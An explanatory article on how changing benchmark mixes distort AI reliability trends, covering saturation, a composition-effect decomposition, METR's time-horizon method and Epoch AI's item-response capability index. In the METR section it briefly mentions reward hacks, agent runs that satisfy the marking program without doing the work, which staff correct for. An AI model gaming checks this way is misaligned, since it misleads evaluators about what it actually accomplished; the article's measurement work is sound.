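# Pitfalls in extrapolating AI reliability trends from changing sets of benchmarks

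## What a reliability trend measures and how a changing set of tests distorts it

A reliability trend is a line on a chart showing how often successive AI systems succeed or fail at a set of tasks. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when a system will be dependable enough for a given job. The tasks usually come from benchmarks, which are tests for scoring AI models. A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a rule for marking the results, and fixed conditions, such as which tools a model may use and how many steps it may take. The *failure rate* is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that do not meet a stated standard. *Reliability* means how rarely a system fails in a stated use. A benchmark gives a failure rate only on its own tasks, so anyone who wants to know a system's reliability in a particular use has to justify inferring it from that rate.

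### From a marked task to a point on a chart

WorkBench, a test of office work first released in 2024, is a fairly simple case. It gives an agent (a model that acts through software tools over several steps) 690 tasks in a simulated office with an inbox of 500 emails, a calendar, customer records and 26 tools. An attempt succeeds if the databases end up in the same state as the answer key. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks and failed about 16. They plotted each model's success rate against its release date and drew a line through the best score reached so far, which can never fall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 60.0%, slightly worse than the much older GPT-4-turbo at 61.3%, so it falls below the line without lowering it.

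Many headline numbers pool several benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how the November 2026 version of the company's Intelligence Index combined nine evaluations. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks. The company runs each task three times, and the share of successes among the 198 attempts makes up 10% of the index. A headline number's *benchmark mix* is the set of tasks behind it and the weight each task receives. A single benchmark also has a mix. WorkBench's designers wrote ten tasks from each template, so the weight of calendar work in the final score depends on how many calendar templates they happened to write.

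An error rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain invented material, computes that rate only over the articles a model agrees to summarize. A model that declines the difficult articles can look more accurate than it is, so Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized alongside its error rate.

### Why the tests keep changing

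A benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the highest score they can realistically get. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies stopped reporting MMLU results. Its lead author then helped write a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4% at its release in early 2025.

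A benchmark is saturated when leading systems solve nearly all of it, so that it no longer separates them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that many leading benchmarks saturate within two years of release, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this sometimes happens within months. Faults and leaked problems shorten a benchmark's useful life further. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives both as reasons for abandoning a set of 500 programming problems it had helped release only 18 months before. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

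Readers don't mistake the drop from 90% on MMLU to 13% on Humanity's Last Exam for a loss of ability, because the two exams have different names. They can make that mistake when the tests behind a score change but the score keeps its name. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, and top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. It changed the index again in June, removing a saturated test and giving more weight to agentic work, and twice more in September, dropping another saturated test and doubling the weight of tests with private questions or answers.

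### Three questions behind one line

A single trend line can conflate three questions: whether the systems improved, whether the tests changed, and whether the tests resemble the use one cares about.

Artificial Analysis re-scores old models on each new version of its Intelligence Index, so improvement can be roughly separated from changes to the test. On 9 June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A week later, after the June revision, it gave the same model 60. By the end of the September revisions it gave the model 50, and two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led the table with 53. The leading score therefore fell by about 12 points between early June and September. Claude Fable 5's scores show that changes to the test lowered the leading score by about 15 points and better systems raised it by 3. Not all of the 15 points come from changes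 to the mix of tests, since the revisions also altered some scoring scales and graders. The graders probably account for little of the drop, because when Artificial Analysis replaced several of them in August, along with the version of one test, most models' scores moved by less than a point.

Repairs to a test can instead make progress look larger than it was. GPT-4's original score on WorkBench, published in 2024, was 43%. Styles and Miller later corrected wrong answer keys and misleading prompts, then scored GPT-4 in the same way on both versions. It got 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. A chart comparing the original 43% with Claude Fable 5's 97.7% on the corrected version would count at least eight points from the repairs as AI progress.

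A test can stay the same over time and still not resemble real use. According to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), many benchmarks state the objective, make the relevant information available or retrievable, give the agent the authority to act, and keep its environment fixed while it works. Real jobs often lack some of these conditions. Styles and Miller point out that a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam, and they regard their completion rates as an optimistic estimate of reliability in deployment. Shifting an index towards more realistic work makes its latest number more useful, but it also makes the trend harder to interpret.

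### Failure ratios, log-odds and the logistic curve

Percentage points are a poor unit for reliability because equal gains can mean very different reductions in failures. A rise in success from 50% to 59% cuts failures from 50 in a hundred to 41, which is less than a fifth. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but it cuts failures from 10 in a hundred to 1. That difference matters to whoever has to find and repair the failures. The WorkBench results show a similar contrast. GPT-4-turbo leads GPT-5.1 by 1.3 points, which amounts to 3% fewer failures. Claude Fable 5 leads its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, by 1.5 points (97.7% to 96.2%), which amounts to about 40% fewer. Ratios near the top rest on small counts, though. The Claude comparison is between 16 failed tasks and 26, so a handful of faulty answer keys could shift the ratio a good deal.

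The failure ratio has the opposite weakness at the bottom of the range. A system that goes from 1% success to 10% has made a large advance, yet its failures have only gone from 99 in a hundred to 90. Log-odds treat both ends alike. The odds of success are the success rate p divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. For 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.60. The log-odds for 10% and 1% are −2.20 and −4.60, so going from 1% to 10% is a gain of 2.40 units, the same as going from 90% to 99%. When failures are rare, a gain in log-odds nearly equals the logarithm of the ratio of the old failure rate to the new one.

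Solving the formula for p gives the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x stands for the log-odds

The curve is shaped like a flattened S. Near 50%, raising x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the success rate, while near 99% it adds about 0.1 points. Statistical models of tests commonly set x = a × (ability − difficulty), where a sets the curve's steepness. A system therefore has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. If ability grows at a constant pace, the score on a fixed test rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens, much as MMLU scores did. A change in how fast the score rises is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed or sped up.

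The plain curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it needs some adjustment to fit real tests. On MMLU, guessing alone scores 25% on average, and faulty questions limit scores to about 93%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) therefore fits a four-parameter logistic curve to the best scores over time on each benchmark, and compares it with a lopsided S-curve and a straight line. The paper also uses the term "moving battery" for the wider problem that the set of informative benchmarks changes over time.

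### Splitting a score change in two

Demographers met the same difficulty long before AI researchers did. One country can have a higher death rate than another merely because its people are older. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference into a part due to the rates within each age group and a part due to the age structure. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. With task types in place of age groups and success rates in place of death rates, it reads:

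change in headline = Σ (average weight × change in success) + Σ (average success × change in weight)

Each sum runs over the task types, and each average is the mean of the old and new values. The left-hand sum is improvement, and the right-hand sum is the *composition effect*, the part of a score change that comes from changes in the tasks or their weights rather than in the system. The split is in percentage points because a headline score averages success rates, not log-odds.

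Suppose a benchmark is 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones. Between two years, the leading system's score rises from 98% to 99% on the easy tasks and from 40% to 55% on the hard ones. Over the same period, the maintainers change the mix to half easy and half hard because they are worried about saturation.

| Task type | Success | Weight | Improvement | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% → 99% | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.65 × 1 = +0.65 | 98.5 × (−0.30) = −29.55 |
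| Hard | 40% → 55% | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.35 × 15 = +5.25 | 47.5 × 0.30 = +14.25 |
| Headline | 86.4% → 77.0% | | +5.9 | −15.3 |

The headline score falls by 9.4 points, with the overall failure rate rising from 13.6% to 23.0%, even though the system now fails half as often on easy tasks and a quarter less often on hard ones. A similar jump occurred in practice when Vectara replaced its set of articles with a larger one containing longer and more difficult texts. The error rates of leading models were much higher than before, as the company had expected.

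The figure of 5.9 points depends on the choice of weights. The improvement is 3.8 points with the old weights and 8.0 with the new ones, because the new mix has more of the hard tasks on which the system gained most. Kitagawa's method averages the old and new weights, so its result is halfway between. None of the three is the true amount of progress. Someone whose own work is 95% easy tasks would do better to use those weights, which give a gain of 1.7 points.

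The formula also needs a success rate for every task type in both periods, which published charts rarely include. If a new benchmark replaces an old one outright, somebody has to run the old systems on the new tasks. Epoch AI did something close to this in February 2026 for its *SWE-bench Verified* chart. It had upgraded the test software and raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models under the new conditions, and by default the chart now shows only results from the upgraded version onwards.

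### A rising headline with no improvement

A shift toward easier tasks can also make a system look more reliable when it has not improved. If a system stays at 98% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones while the share of easy tasks rises from 50% to 80%, its overall success rate climbs from 69.0% to 86.4%. Its failure rate drops from 31.0% to 13.6%, even though the improvement term is zero. If the system had slipped to 97% on easy tasks and 38% on hard ones, its overall success rate would still have risen to 85.2%.

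SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported faults in open-source software, and SWE-bench Lite is a deliberately easier subset. In August 2024 the top scores were 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) groups the tasks by how long a human developer would need to fix them and compares results within each group. Success rates within each group appear to be the same on both sets, so the gap seems to come from Lite's larger share of easy tasks.

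OpenAI's own selection, SWE-bench Verified, is a harder case for the formula. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Although the model was the same, its success rate rose within the bands of difficulty, because human reviewers had removed problems with vague descriptions or unfair checks, some of them close to impossible, from every band. A split by difficulty alone would count part of that gain as improvement. A further split into sound and defective problems would count that part as composition. The improvement term measures improvement only if the tasks within each type have stayed comparable, and whoever applies the formula has to check that separately.

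Researchers have three main ways to estimate trends when the set of tests changes. The first extrapolates time horizons. A time horizon is the time humans need to complete tasks on which a fitted curve predicts a given AI success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The second uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale, to connect benchmarks that have few systems in common. The third measures reliability separately from accuracy. Advocates of these approaches disagree about which tasks to choose, what can still be learned from a saturated test, how far to trust changing graders and possibly leaked questions, whether a trend at 50% success also holds at 99%, and whether any of these trends holds for real work.

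## The case for extrapolating time horizons

An hour of skilled human work keeps its meaning when the tasks change, whereas a score of 60 on Artificial Analysis's index means something different from one version to the next. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore rates each system by its time horizon, which is usually how long skilled humans take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, on the same chart as o3 from 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. An ordinary benchmark could hardly compare the two, because GPT-2 would fail nearly everything that is difficult for o3.

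In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this anchoring of ability to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart. They mention an earlier example from education, the Lexile Framework for reading. The anchor lets METR add longer tasks when the old ones become too easy and keep reporting results in the same unit.

Human time is a useful unit because it helps predict which tasks AI systems find difficult. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success from task to task. When METR announced the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it suggested that agents often seem to have the skills for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. A longer horizon would then partly reflect greater reliability. If an agent had a constant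 chance of a fatal mistake per step, halving that chance would roughly double the length of task it could finish half the time.

A small review of transcripts supports this account. Kwa and colleagues categorized 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, and o1 only twice. However, o1's failures came from harder tasks, and in half of those failures it gave up too early.

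### From timed tasks to a success curve

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench covers machine-learning research. The authors wrote the third set, SWAA, to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. They wrote its tasks before running any model on them, so the models' results could not influence which tasks were included.

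| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write fast graphics-chip code for computing running totals |

A program marks every attempt. The authors convert any graded score into a pass or a fail, using a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem.

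Skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. On HCAST, they worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that could time very short answers. The study drew on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the completion times of 21 HCAST tasks.

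A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary mean is two and a half. A few very long completion times tend to pull up the ordinary mean, and the authors found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better.

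Leaving out failed attempts is harder to defend, because the people who finish a difficult task are likely to be the quick ones. The authors answer that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on. They accept that the choice probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since people's success rates on those tasks were often below 50%. They would then be underestimating the horizons of the best models, and perhaps the pace of progress.

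To test AI models, METR pairs each one with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. The 2025 study ran each of these agents about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task, according to its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff then check for reward hacks, which are runs that satisfy the marking program without doing the work as intended, and correct the scores where necessary.

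Some tasks belong to the same family, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one. To keep large families from dominating the results, each task gets a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a single unrelated task.

The next step is the logistic curve from the previous section, with the log of human time as the difficulty:

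log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes humans. The fit finds two numbers for each agent: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Item response theory would work out each task's difficulty from the AI results, whereas METR takes it from the human times. The formula is easier to read as odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

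If an agent's 50% horizon is h, its odds of completing a task of length t are modeled as (h/t)^β, where β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

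An agent with a 50% chance of success at its horizon may still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Earlier attempts at the same tasks would therefore have predicted most of its failures at that length.

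### From success curves to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line by least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The horizon estimates do not use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential pattern is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. They do not challenge this finding.

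The first results, from March 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months. The paper's figure is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. o3's time horizon is 3,300 times GPT-2's, nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. Task families were drawn at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and the doubling time was recalculated for each of 10,000 such samples. The spread of the results shows how much the doubling time might have differed with another set of tasks of the same kind, but not with tasks of a different kind.

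The same procedure gives much wider intervals for single models. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. But the errors are largely correlated across models, because drawing easier or harder tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. If all horizons were too high by the same factor, correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore say they are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

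"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" tests whether its trend holds under different methods and data. Changing the task weights, changing the fitting method and adding random noise to the human times all made little difference. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about the same rate as the 50% horizon. With the SWAA tasks dropped and only models from 2023 to 2025 included, growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, which the paper considers close enough for the two trends to agree. Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI has since abandoned, but the doubling time was about 70 days. Part of that difference may be because the annotators seem to have underestimated how long people need, particularly for the easiest problems.

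*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, has since tested the weakest input, the time humans take to complete the tasks. It allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guesses instead of treating these times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but individual horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

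### Why METR chose an exponential

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for the growth in time horizons across models from 2019 to March 2025. Linear growth adds the same number of minutes each year, while exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the horizon reaches infinity at a definite date. METR reports that the exponential curve fitted much better than either alternative.

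A straight line doesn't fit the growth in time horizons. A line from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes would put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at more than an hour, but Nguyen and Fithian give it a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

A fourth candidate is the logistic curve, this time for the growth of the horizon over the years, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. METR rejects it because the growth has shown no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences between points can produce very different ceilings, so one could learn almost nothing from the fit about where growth ends.

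This is a sound reason not to fit a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The authors have no theory that requires a constant doubling time, and they expect the pace may change. They think that training models specifically as agents, and later automating AI research, would more likely speed it up, while limits on computing power could slow it. They also note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth would have to become faster than exponential.

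### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. METR had enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's next set of measurements, with a new group of tasks called TH2. It estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

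According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

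The human times for such long tasks are estimates. Timing several engineers on a project that lasts for weeks would be expensive, and METR already relied on estimates for shorter tasks. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The unit therefore stays the same as tasks get longer, but there is less evidence for how long each task takes.

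Horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, and by a factor of 3.3 if they double every seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A one-month horizon, or 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach it in roughly spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, starting from 66 hours moves the date to summer 2026, and starting from 5.3 hours moves it to summer 2027.

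The calculation also shows why such large errors in the horizons are tolerable. The faster horizons grow, the less an error in the starting value changes the forecast date. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which is a delay of nearly two years if horizons double every seven months, but only one year if they double every 3.6 months.

### What the authors claim for a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues write that a time horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed on those tasks. They claim that horizons on their software tasks have grown exponentially, and that if the results generalize to real software work, AI will be able to automate many month-long tasks within about five years of the paper. They also list reasons the results might not generalize, such as that their tasks rarely penalize a single mistake and never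 involve working with other agents.

A horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing each fault reveals the next.

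METR denies that an 8-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields may be very different. Most jobs also involve other people and results that software can't score. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes someone new to it, such as a freelance contractor, who needs more time than an employee who knows the project.

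That last difference can be large. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from METR's own code to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If these few issues are typical, an eight-hour horizon could correspond to roughly 30 to 90 minutes of work by someone who knows the code.

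It is equally misleading to take an eight-hour horizon to mean "as good as a person with eight hours". When the authors applied their formula to the human attempts, people who could be paid for up to eight hours per task had a horizon of only about an hour and a half. The authors consider that figure artificially low, for the same reasons they left out failed attempts. Models can therefore pass the measured human horizon long before they match people who have an ordinary reason to finish the job.

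METR claims that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. However, it has published no measurement of the 99% horizon, the task length at which a system fails once in a hundred attempts, because this would require many more short tasks and a few flawed tasks could distort the result.

### What would count as evidence against the trend

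If several new frontier models in a row fell below the trend line, that would be the clearest evidence against the extrapolation. If horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months and then stopped growing for six months, they would be about a third of the predicted length. One model below the line would prove little because each estimate is uncertain. But METR sets aside the logistic curve because growth has not slowed, so a lasting slowdown would remove that reason.

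So far the forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that the long-run pace implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. This is evidence against the seven-month doubling time, but not against exponential growth.

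The recent shortening of doubling times makes the choice of curve less secure. On METR's figures from January 2026, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Either an exponential whose rate has increased or the early part of a hyperbola would produce this pattern. The comparison that favored the exponential ended in March 2025. Anyone who extends the line now has to choose how far back to start it, and that choice changes the forecast more than most of the checks on the slope did.

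The time a task takes humans could also stop tracking how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this nearly happens between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for the models. A time horizon can grow quickly through such a range with little gain in ability. If difficulty also rose very little among the longest tasks, a few rapid doublings there would mean much less progress than they appear to.

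Errors in the human times would have to grow with task length to change the trend, and even then only a large error would change it much. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the doubling time would rise to 5.4 months. ErnestScribbler names one such error that the public data can't rule out: METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks. That would make long tasks look too short, so correcting it would make progress look faster.

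"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also compares progress on tidy and messy tasks. It scores the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would suggest, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no plateau on the messier ones. If progress on the messy tasks stalled while the tidy ones kept improving, the trend would describe only the tidier half of the suite and would no longer be a good guide to software work in general.

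## The case for placing all benchmarks on one scale

METR has to know or estimate how long people take on each task before it can compute a time horizon, and most benchmarks don't include those times. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, can place tests on one scale without them. It works from scores alone, provided that enough test-takers sat more than one exam.

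Data from the research organization Epoch AI on three mathematics tests show why AI forecasters need to link benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME but 25% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. Each test separates models only within a narrow band of ability. If the bands overlap, a forecaster can link the tests and follow one trend for longer than any single test would allow.

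Ho and colleagues developed a method for placing benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch.

### How overlapping results fix the scale

The index rests on one formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

Here σ is the logistic curve described earlier, C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

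Suppose an early model took only an old test, a late model took only a new one, and a third model took both. For simplicity, give both tests a slope of 1 and set the old test's difficulty to 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not run | 0 |
| Shared | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Late | not run | 60% | 3.99 |

The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so that is the shared model's capability. Its 20% on the new test has log-odds of −1.39, so the new test's difficulty is 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58 (after rounding). The late model's 60% on the new test puts its capability 0.41 above that difficulty, at 3.99. The formula predicts that the late model would score 98% on the old test and the early model 3% on the new one, although nobody ran either evaluation.

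One shared model is enough only because the example assumes the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, the late model's capability would be 3.09. A second shared model that scored 75% on the old test would show which slope is correct, because it should get about 8% on the new test if the slope is 1 and about 3% if it is 2.

A link between two tests is also fragile when the shared model scores near the top or bottom of either one. If the shared model had scored 95% on the old test instead of 90%, the late model's estimated capability would be 0.75 higher. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the five models with scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME all scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second, so the link between the two depends heavily on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

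Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the remaining scores. They did not use release dates or computing power in the fit, so they did not assume the steady rise in frontier capability that they found.

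### Two reference models and the size of a point

Scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale, because the predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old language test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Because these two values are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. These intervals can be wide. One Epoch AI dataset puts GPT-4 at 125.8, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

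Fixing two values on the scale doesn't guarantee that one point means the same amount of progress everywhere on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a given test is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, but nothing in the scores shows that these gains are equal. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine little more than the models' order.

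School testing has the same problem. Lewis notes that when testers link exams for successive grades, the linking method can affect whether children's learning appears to speed up or slow down. On the index, Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had the opposite impression.

Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve. The objection therefore does little to undermine the ranking of models, but it weakens any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down, because such claims compare distances in different parts of the scale.

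### When a benchmark joins or saturates

The Epoch Capabilities Index handles a change in the benchmark mix better than an average does. When Artificial Analysis moved its index, which is an average, towards harder tests, Claude Fable 5's score fell by about 15 points. The Epoch index gives a hard new test a high difficulty rating, so models that do as well on it as expected keep roughly the same capability score.

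Scores still move a little, because Epoch AI refits all the models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in one dataset and 146.8 in a later one. A new test can shift scores more if it favors some models. The choice of tests also determines how much weight each one gets. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

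The difficulty of a new test is uncertain when nearly every model fails it. Most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the test's difficulty. Scores on saturated tests lie on the flat top. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, 99% and 99.5% are 3.3 index points apart, or about three months of progress at the recent pace, but a few faulty questions could produce the same difference. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This keeps the scale stable, but the scores near 100%, which matter most to someone who needs a reliable system, contribute least to the index.

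### One ability or several

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single number for capability makes sense only if this is true. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement exists because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of models agree more than they would on a handful of current ones.

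The single number also predicts a measure outside the index, METR's time horizon. Across models with both measurements, it explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual benchmarks, the 18 with enough data explained a median of 62%.

But models from different companies depart from the formula in consistent ways. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data, found a second component and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

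A four-axis version of the index, fitted in August 2026, includes human test-takers. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and about as well as guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single axis can rank both groups correctly. The four axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated fits agreed on the axes only after the analysts built in assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on its predecessor, and four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently. The data are good evidence that there are several abilities, but much weaker evidence for these four in particular.

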